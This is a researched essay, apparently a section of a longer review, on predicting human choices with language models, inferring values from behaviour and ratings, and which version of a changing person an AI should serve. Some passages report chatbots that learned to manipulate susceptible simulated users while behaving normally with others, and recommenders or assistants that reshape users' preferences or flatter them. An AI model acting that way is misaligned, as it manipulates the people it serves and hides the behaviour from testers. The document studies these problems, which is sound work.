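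| | Extra points for headlines from one's own side over the other side's | Share of variation due to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | about 0 | 16.8% |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human results, but a researcher who had used the small Llama model would have concluded that labels matter enormously and that people rate their own side's headlines no higher than the other side's. Without the human data, the researcher could not have known which model to trust. Hoq and Weninger also cite replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on something else, such as a person's politics.

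Hoq and Weninger describe the effect of the labels as belief updating, but each person saw the headlines in only one form. The experiment therefore compared the averages of two groups and did not measure whether any individual changed their mind. A model could match both averages without being able to predict which people a label would sway.

### From one task to another

A person's behaviour in one task might predict their choices in another better than a description of the person does. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a public dataset of 261,551 decisions by 591 people. The dataset covers 12 tasks, three in each of four categories, and each person was assigned two categories. The researchers trained a fairly small language model, first on Psych-101 and then on this dataset, to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another.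 They tested it on people who were not in the training data.

To check that the model was using information about the person, the researchers sometimes gave it a stranger's behaviour, or no behaviour at all, instead of the person's own. The table shows the negative log-likelihoods.

| Tasks to predict | Person's own behaviour | A stranger's behaviour | No behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which options pay | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
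| Weighing risk, reward and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Judging categories and quantities | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The comparison with a stranger is the most informative because the model receives the same kind of text in both cases. A person's own behaviour helped modestly in all four categories. The largest gain was for risk and delay, where the average probability the model assigned to the actual choice rose from about 42% to 45%. There was hardly any gain for categories and quantities.

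Some of this may reflect how erratically people choose rather than what they want, because that tendency also carried over between tasks in the study by Eckstein and colleagues. But erratic choice probably doesn't explain all of it. After the model had processed a person's slot-machine choices and a description of a card game, Asano and colleagues could partly infer from its internal state how much risk that person took in the card game.

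The model did less well on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers left a task out of the second round of training, Cross-Centaur predicted it better than the version trained only on Psych-101 in 9 of 12 cases and worse in the other 3, mostly by small margins.

### Half an hour is too short for values to change

None of these datasets follows people long enough to observe a change in values. Each transcript in Psych-101 and Psych-201 covers one session. Psych-201 draws on a few studies of how stable people's behaviour is over time, but its developers describe no link between sessions of the same person. If Nora had taken part before and after she gave up meat, a model would treat her as two people with different tastes. Asano and colleagues did link each person's tasks, but the median participant finished them all in 36 minutes.

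The models can predict one kind of change, in which people's beliefs change but their goal stays the same. People who play slot machines for points learn which machine gives the most points, and Centaur predicts their choices as they learn. The experimenter has fixed the goal of winning points in advance.

Centaur's success is not evidence that a language model can predict changes in a person's values, but its critics have not shown that this is impossible. A developer who uses such a model to predict what someone will want next year has to assume either that the person's values will stay the same or that the model can predict a kind of change nobody has tested it on.

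A fair test would need records of the same people over many years, like the long-running panels used to study values. It would also need a score besides average negative log-likelihood. Suppose 2% of people make a lasting change over two years. A model that gives everyone a 2% chance of changing has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.098. A much better model might correctly give a tenth of the people an 11% chance and everyone else a 1% chance. It would have found a group 11 times as likely to change as the rest, but its score would improve only to 0.085. Researchers could easily overlook this improvement if they looked only at the average, so they should also report how many of the people a model picks out go on to change.

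## Why values cannot simply be read off behaviour

A model can predict someone's choices without representing what they want. An AI system that acts on a person's behalf needs to represent what they want, because it will encounter situations the person never faced and should not copy their mistakes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer what people want from what they do.

### Working backwards from actions to wants

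In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome, and learns which actions bring the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's actions and infers a reward function to represent what they want. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the most common models assume that people choose the actions that best get them what they want, with or without some noise. The best-known noisy version is the logistic choice rule, extended to sequences of actions.

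For a single choice the calculation is short. If Nora takes sausage at 73 of 100 lunches and lentils at 27, the rule gives

vA − vB = s × ln(73/27) ≈ s

As before, we can't infer the noise s from choices alone, but this matters little because a different s only rescales the numbers without changing her ranking.

A wrong assumption about Nora's situation does more harm. If the AI doesn't account for the canteen often running out of sausage, it will infer that she likes lentils. The method also assumes that her wants stay fixed. An AI that pools her lunches from before and after she changed her mind could infer that she is indifferent, even though she never was.

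### One slice of cake, four explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that an observer cannot infer anything about what a person wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how rational the person is. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns the reward function into actions, and the observer sees only the actions.

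Suppose Tom, who has told his friends he is on a diet, eats a slice of cake. We would predict this from any row of this table.

| What Tom wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Cake | He does whatever gets him most of what he wants |
| Good health | He gives in when there is cake in front of him |
| To avoid cake | He always does the opposite of what he wants |
| Nothing | He eats cake regardless |

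The third explanation fits exactly as well as the first, although it sounds absurd. Suppose that in the first, cake is worth 1, fruit is worth 0 and Tom picks the option with the higher value. In the third, cake is worth −1, fruit is still worth 0 and Tom picks the option with the lower value.

Watching Tom for longer wouldn't settle what he values. If he crosses the road before reaching the bakery, he looks more like a weak-willed man who wants to be healthy, but an observer could also say that he loves cake and happens to like the other side of the road. The observer can explain any behaviour by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever Tom does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which makes him perfectly rational by definition. More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what Tom would do in every possible situation.

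Caution doesn't help much either. For any plan an AI might follow, there is some reward function under which the plan's loss is at least half the largest loss possible. An AI that can't rule out any reward function therefore can't guarantee a smaller loss than that.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose a program that reproduces all of Tom's behaviour needs at least 10,000 lines. Any full explanation must reproduce the same behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The explanation "Tom wants nothing and just behaves like this" needs only a few more lines, as does "Tom wants to do exactly what he does". Both are useless, but they are about as simple as a full explanation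 can be.

An explanation that most people would accept also has to specify which of Tom's actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information, partly because people disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change their mind about it after hearing an argument. They offer this as a conjecture, so someone may still find a short program that separates wants from mistakes.

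Their argument about perverse explanations is firmer. An observer can take the right account of Tom, whatever it is, and reverse both his wants and the way he acts on them. The reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a line or two. An AI therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Tom loves cake or hates it. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes their favourite explanation the shortest.

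### Assumptions that break the tie

An AI needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, it could assume that people usually manage to do what they want, which rules out the perverse Tom. It could also treat regret as a sign of a mistake. If Tom is annoyed with himself the next morning, that would then be evidence that he is weak-willed rather than that he simply loves cake.

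People seem to use assumptions like these all the time, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. Developers could collect people's judgements about irrationality, or ask Tom what he wants. But Tom's statement that he wants to lose weight is also behaviour, and it is evidence of what he wants only if he is sincere and knows what he wants. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people explained choices they had never made, show that sincerity is not enough.

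Another source of evidence about someone's values is the process that produces their behaviour. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. If her decision depends on the cards and not on Bob's manner, she is probably after the money. To apply this test to a real person, researchers would have to know what the signals in the brain represent, which requires further assumptions.

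AI can still learn something about values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, and quite weak assumptions are enough to rule out the strangest explanations. It is harder to tell whether Tom loves cake or is weak-willed, because sensible people who know him well could disagree.

### When the model of human error is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people make mistakes will be wrong in some details. Suppose eating cake is worth 3 to Tom and the health benefit of refusing is worth 10, but he gives later benefits only a fifth of their proper weight. When he sees the cake, refusing it seems worth 2, so he eats it. An AI that assumes he gives later benefits their full weight will infer that he values the health benefit at less than 3.

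Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied errors like this with simulated people in *Human irrationality*. When the AI knew what kind of irrationality a person had, some kinds made it harder than others to infer what the person wanted. But these differences were small compared with the loss of accuracy from assuming that everyone was rational apart from some noise.

Smaller mistakes about people can also do serious damage. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of observed actions, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the AI assumes, but whose true reward function is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

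The construction makes the person behave slightly oddly only around the actions in the data. Suppose the AI has seen Tom turn a steering wheel by 12.31 degrees. The constructed Tom is unusually likely to choose angles very close to 12.31, and otherwise steers as the AI expects. The odd range is so narrow that it hardly affects his overall behaviour, but all the AI's evidence comes from inside it. Hong and his co-authors think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

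They also proved a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is the average difference between the probabilities it gives to actions and the person's real ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant c roughly measures how much the actions reveal about the reward. Halving the model's error halves the bound, so better psychology would lead to better inferences.

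The bound holds only if, as the reward for some goal rises, an action that has started to become less likely does not become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, but the bound's prediction held up in their tests. These included simulated people who were short-sighted or thought they had more control than they did, and a model of how ten real people played a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the AI's model of the players became more accurate, its estimate of the reward improved steadily. However, the AI had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and a person's values are much more complicated.

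Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Suppose one reward function gives cake 0.01 and fruit 0, and another gives cake −0.01 and fruit 0. The numbers are very close, but an AI that used the wrong function would do the opposite of what Tom wants. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank every way of behaving in the same order. They use it to work out exactly which mistakes in a behavioural model leave the error in the reward below a given limit, and conclude that very mild mistakes can lead to very large errors.

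The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate show what could go wrong if a developer has no further guarantee about how people err, and Hong and colleagues show that the results are better if human errors are well behaved. The preference reversals described earlier give some reason to doubt that human errors are well behaved, since the same person can seem to prefer one of two bets when choosing between them but put a higher price on the other.

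### How a reward model learns from ratings

Developers of chatbots avoid some of these difficulties by asking people to compare replies directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies and say which is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each reply a number, and developers then train the chatbot towards replies with high numbers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, set out the usual formula:

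P(rater prefers A) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

This is the logistic choice rule again, with rA and rB as the rewards of the two replies and the noise set to 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' answers as probable as possible. If 90% of raters prefer A, the best fit puts rA above rB by ln(90/10), or about 2.2.

A rater with no settled view usually has to pick a reply anyway, and the reward model is trained on that pick as if it were a firm preference. Suppose 40% of raters have no view and choose at random, while 90% of the others prefer reply A. A then wins 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74% of comparisons, and the difference in reward between the two replies, measured in log-odds, shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.0. The reward model still ranks A first, but it represents a strong preference among some raters as a mild one among all of them.

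Raters with no settled view distort the results more if something irrelevant sways them. Suppose 40% of raters have no settled view and pick reply B 80% of the time because it is longer, while 60% of the other raters prefer A. Then A wins 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks B first even though most raters with a settled view preferred A.

### Do ratings express preferences?

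Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | What they suggest doing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater puts a preference together from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with care |
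| Measurement artefact | The rater misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | Train on it |

To tell them apart, the researchers propose four tests of consistency. Developers can ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. None of these tests would reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, if both apply their own meaning consistently.

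Ghafouri and colleagues tried versions of these tests on two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Because the researchers picked out only inconsistent cases, these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also relied on judgement, and a rater might have scored the greeting according to how the rest of the conversation was going.

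In PluriHarms, the other dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests they considered equivalent, and in 17% of cases a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. The figure was 5% for two harmless questions about a bank's executives and 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

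### The two headline figures

According to the paper's abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, one of the two datasets it mentions, flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points.

The second figure, 13.2 points, is how much more harm the more consistent half of the raters saw than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

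The flipped verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine the two counts, in which case removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half would probably also flip some close verdicts, but the simulation did not include that comparison.

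"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. It refers to how much a person's ratings vary between different prompts on one theme, relative to how much they vary in general. Someone who gives 100 to every prompt about cruelty to animals counts as consistent on that theme, but someone who gives 40 to a story about teasing a cat and 100 to one about torturing it may count as inconsistent, although they only distinguished a mild case from a severe one. This definition could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The differences between ratings of identical replies are better evidence that raters contradict themselves.

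### What averaging can repair

The standard answer to worries about inconsistent raters is that, with enough raters, their errors cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this is right if the noise is independent, follows the same pattern for every reply, and isn't too unusual in form. The reward model then ranks replies by their average subjective value. This covers the raters who tossed a coin, but not those swayed by length, because their errors favoured one reply over the other.

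Averaging also fails when people want different things for reasons missing from the reward model's data, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. In their example, a chatbot advising students on college applications could mention a grant for poorer families. Suppose 80 students in 100 are well off and lose 1 point of subjective value by reading about the grant, while the other 20 gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 points on average, but students prefer the reply without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that reply higher. Collecting comparisons from more students would only reinforce this result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average subjective values from comparisons alone, which show the reply someone prefers but not how strongly they prefer it.

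The date of a rating can be hidden context too. If Nora rates recipes for a chatbot before and after she gives up meat, the reward model will treat her two sets of ratings as conflicting votes.

### Clear questions and distributions of reward

Another reply is that many rating tasks have a clear answer, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and it fits the kidney studies, in which people hardly ever departed from their usual choice on easy pairs. Developers can therefore trust ratings of plain quality more than ratings of harm or political neutrality. But they also want chatbots to handle questions of harm and politics well, and the reply doesn't help with those.

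Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version uses an average reward and a spread for each reply. A close vote can then mean either that the two replies are about equally good or that their value depends on information the model isn't given.

They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had compared replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but they did not tell the model which criterion each rater had used. The content of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when they trained the model on the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture correctly indicated that the data left out something important, in this case the rater's criterion.

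Penalising answers with widely spread rewards can also make a system more cautious. The researchers tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. With the penalty, the best distributional model did so for 13%, though it was about 2 percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. Without the penalty, it preferred the harmful answer for 32%.

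A wide spread of ratings isn't enough to identify its cause, though. Two groups with opposite settled views could produce it, and so could people who changed their minds halfway through, or people who had no view at all. A developer might want to respect the disagreement in the first case, use only the latest ratings in the second and ignore the ratings in the third.

### Asking again

Repeating questions can help to separate these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of items twice, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, a rater who chooses between two replies at random will match their earlier answer about 10 times, give or take 2, while one who is 90% consistent will match it about 18 times. That is enough to spot people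 who answer at random, but not to reliably tell 80% consistent raters from 90% consistent ones. To detect changes of mind as well as noise, developers would also need to repeat some items weeks apart. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether leaving out inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, produces a better reward model.

Developers could also show raters their conflicting answers and ask them to reconsider. In the experiment on pairs of equivalent moral cases, people became more consistent when they saw the two cases side by side. The same approach could make ratings less noisy but, as in that experiment, it would not show which answer was right.

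## Which version of a changing person an AI should follow

Developers can learn that someone has changed by asking repeated questions, but the answers don't determine which of that person's preferences an AI should now act on. Developers would still face this choice even if an AI could read people's preferences perfectly at every moment.

### A news app that can read its user's mind

Suppose Bob uses a news app for 30 days, and each day it shows him either ordinary news or conspiracy stories. Bob starts out hating conspiracy stories. A day of them turns him into a believer, and a day of ordinary news turns him back. This case adapts an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The two versions of Bob give a day's news these subjective values:

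| | Ordinary news | Conspiracy stories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob the sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

The app has these numbers and can predict exactly how Bob will change. It still needs a rule for which Bob's numbers to use, because each version of Bob has an opinion about all 30 days, including the days when he would be the other version.

| Who judges the 30 days | Ordinary news every day | Conspiracy stories every day |
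|---|---|---|
| The sceptic | 300 | −3,000 |
| The believer | −3,000 | 3,000 |
| Whichever version Bob is that day | 300 | 2,800 |

In the last row, the first day of conspiracy stories subtracts 100 points because Bob is still a sceptic, and each of the other 29 days adds 100. The stories would total 0 points over two days, against 20 for ordinary news, but 100 over three days, against 30. An app that follows this rule will therefore turn Bob into a believer if it plans at least three days ahead. Bob will be happier from the second day on, although as a sceptic he would have been appalled.

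Carroll and his co-authors argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time in effect follow this last rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

### A reward function that can change

Developers often model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which covers anything in the person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. Carroll and colleagues say the AI influences someone if that person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

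To add up the rewards, developers now have to fill in the question marks:

total = reward on day 1 (judged by ?) + reward on day 2 (judged by ?) + ...

The researchers compare eight ways of doing this.

| Rule | Whose preferences count for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His own on each day | Rewards the app for making him a believer |
| Final | His own at the end | Rewards this even if the app has only one day |
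| Initial | His own at the start | If he starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had each day without the app | Gives up on helping him change for the better |
| Constrained real-time | His own on each day, but the app must not influence them | Forbids helpful influence too |
| Myopic | His own today, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of the version a developer considers right | Someone has to choose that version |
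| Unambiguously desirable | Every version must like the result at least as much as the app doing nothing | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

The initial rule can do harm, even though it looks safe because the app seems to gain nothing by changing Bob. A therapy chatbot that followed it would go on encouraging a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking if the patient believed in them at the start. The rule can also lead an AI to make someone miserable. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. If an AI talked him into becoming one, he would come to hate the life. Judged by his original ambition, the AI should still talk him into becoming a poet and keep him one, even though he would then rate each period of his life at −10.

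Having an AI plan less far ahead helps in some cases and hurts in others. An app that plans three days ahead converts Bob, while one that plans only two days ahead leaves him alone. But clickbait gets a click today and reduces the user's trust later, so an app that plans only for today will keep using it. According to the researchers, YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

Rules that restrict influence can fail in the opposite way. Diana is tired, lying on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise, she will feel energetic and be glad it did. The constrained rule forbids the nudge because it would change her preferences. The "unambiguously desirable" rule forbids it because the tired Diana objects. This rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a news app because it always has to show something.

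Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's. If the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no formula that uses only these numbers can get both cases right. A fuller description would distinguish them, for instance by including that the conspiracy stories are false. The researchers reply that developers can't list everything relevant in advance for an AI that handles all sorts of situations. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone will see no conflict between the cases.

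The researchers chose the numbers in these small examples, so the examples prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends who change their minds.

### Do real systems change people?

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to pick them out and treat the rest normally, so a developer who tested such a chatbot on typical users could easily miss the problem. Language models played the users, though, and real people may respond differently.

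Field experiments suggest that what a feed shows people can change their attitudes slightly. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of more than 1,200 X users for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing users fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms warmed their feelings towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more cooled those feelings by about the same amount. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on political polarisation. The two results are compatible because Piccardi's team targeted one kind of post, while a chronological feed changes many things at once.

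Neither experiment tested whether a recommender pushes people towards views that make them click more, as the app does with Bob. The persuasion experiments with chatbots found larger effects, but the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade people.

### Present, future or better-informed preferences

The best argument for following people's current preferences is that they have a right to run their own lives. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refused, it would let her old instruction override her current decision. But an AI can change people's current preferences. If developers train the assistant to keep Alice satisfied, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to please without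 them. Her request for fast food would then be sincere, but the assistant would have influenced it.

Later preferences have the advantage of hindsight. Diana knows how the exercise felt, and students are sometimes grateful for homework they resented. But an AI judged only by a person's final preferences can do well by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this rule, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. This could help explain why chatbots flatter people.

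Richard Pettigrew, who argued against L. A. Paul that people can choose transformative experiences rationally, proposes a compromise in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. A person should give some weight to their past, present and future selves and choose the option with the best weighted total. This ignores nobody and needs only a small addition to standard decision theory. To apply it to Bob, let w be the weight on the sceptic and 1 − w the weight on the believer:

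ordinary news = 300w − 3,000(1 − w)

conspiracy stories = −3,000w + 3,000(1 − w)

Ordinary news scores higher only if w is above about 0.65. With equal weights, conspiracy stories score 0 and ordinary news scores −1,350, so the app should show Bob conspiracy stories. The choice therefore depends on the weights, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* how hard it is to say what they should be. Also, Pettigrew is writing about people who choose for themselves, whereas the app would have to set the weights for Bob.

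The compromise also assumes that a point is worth the same to both versions of Bob. If the sceptic learned that the believer was about to outvote him, he could protect himself by rating conspiracy stories at −1,000. The believer could then raise his own ratings, and so on without end.

Perhaps the app should instead follow what Bob would want if he knew more and had thought carefully about it. This works well if the believer enjoys the stories only because he thinks they are true, since a better-informed Bob wouldn't want them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this approach can handle changes that come from learning. But it doesn't help when neither version of a person is better informed than the other. For example, if Nora has a child and comes to care less about her career, she may not have corrected any mistake.

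An AI would also have to guess what a person would have concluded from reflection that never took place. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach the ideal state of mind some philosophers describe, which in one version requires knowing everything. If people construct preferences while they think, there may be no single conclusion to guess. For instance, if query theory is right, Bob might reach different conclusions depending on which reasons he considered first.

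### Standards for the role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role and treat preferences only as information about how to do so. A good librarian, for example, helps both sceptics and believers find what they ask for, doesn't present rumours as fact, and doesn't try to convert either group. The researchers describe a good AI assistant in similar terms. It doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it leaves hard choices to that person while giving them good information. It respects the values behind a request and lets them develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm others.

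In their view, RLHF already works this way, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Raters judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, and seldom say what they would want in their own lives. The reward model therefore learns an approximate standard for judging replies.

We can also use roles to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which we could not do with the numbers. People hire a personal trainer partly to push them when they don't feel like exercising, but people don't install a news app to become conspiracy theorists. Alice's case is harder because she gave her assistant two conflicting roles.

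The main objection to the proposal is that it relies on the distinction it was supposed to replace. Under it, a good assistant lets people's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but someone still has to decide which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit they have no definitive criteria and think society will have to decide on them collectively. Standards also change over time, and according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the usual training methods fix their target when developers collect the ratings, while users and the world keep changing.

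Even so, role-based standards seem the most practical of these answers for everyday use. People have long judged whether a doctor or teacher has overstepped, but they have rarely had to weigh one version of a person against another.

### Telling legitimate change from illegitimate change

Most people would want an AI to respect a change of mind that came from learning or reflection, and to disregard one that came from fatigue or manipulation. Keswani and colleagues similarly distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes. To apply this distinction, an AI has to know why someone changed their mind, and it can seldom tell this from their choices alone.

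Suppose Nora used to read long reports in her news app and now reads only headlines. She may have found that the reports rarely told her anything useful, in which case the app should show her fewer. She may have a new job that leaves her tired on weekday evenings, but still want the reports at weekends. Or the app may have stopped recommending good reports, so she gave up looking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on this last kind of change, in which people's preferences adapt to what is available. Nora's clicks could be the same in all three cases.

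Developers have techniques for different kinds of change, but each can do harm if they misjudge why a person's choices changed. Keswani and colleagues mention methods that give extra weight to a person's latest choices, which suit someone whose preferences have matured, and methods that tolerate random errors, which suit someone whose attention wanders. Giving extra weight to the latest choices of someone who is getting tired makes the AI learn most from that person's worst answers. The researchers suggest continuing to ask questions of people whose preferences are still forming.

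Keswani and his co-authors also recommend asking people why they chose as they did. The explanations may help, but choice blindness shows that even sincere ones can be wrong.

Developers could measure a system's own effect by withholding some of its recommendations from randomly chosen users. Suppose 30% of users who see political commentary change their views on some issue within a year, compared with 10% of those who don't see it. If the commentary never prevents a change, it caused about two-thirds of the changes among the people who saw it. The experiment wouldn't show which people changed because of the commentary, so a developer still couldn't tell whether Nora was one of them.

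Knowing that the AI caused a change doesn't settle the matter either. If the app recommends an accurate investigation and Bob gives up a false belief after reading it, few people would object to the app's influence. A developer could ask whether the information was true, whether Bob had a fair chance to notice the influence and resist it, and whether he would accept the change if he knew how it came about. But successful manipulation can pass that last test, because Bob the believer might thank the app for showing him the truth.
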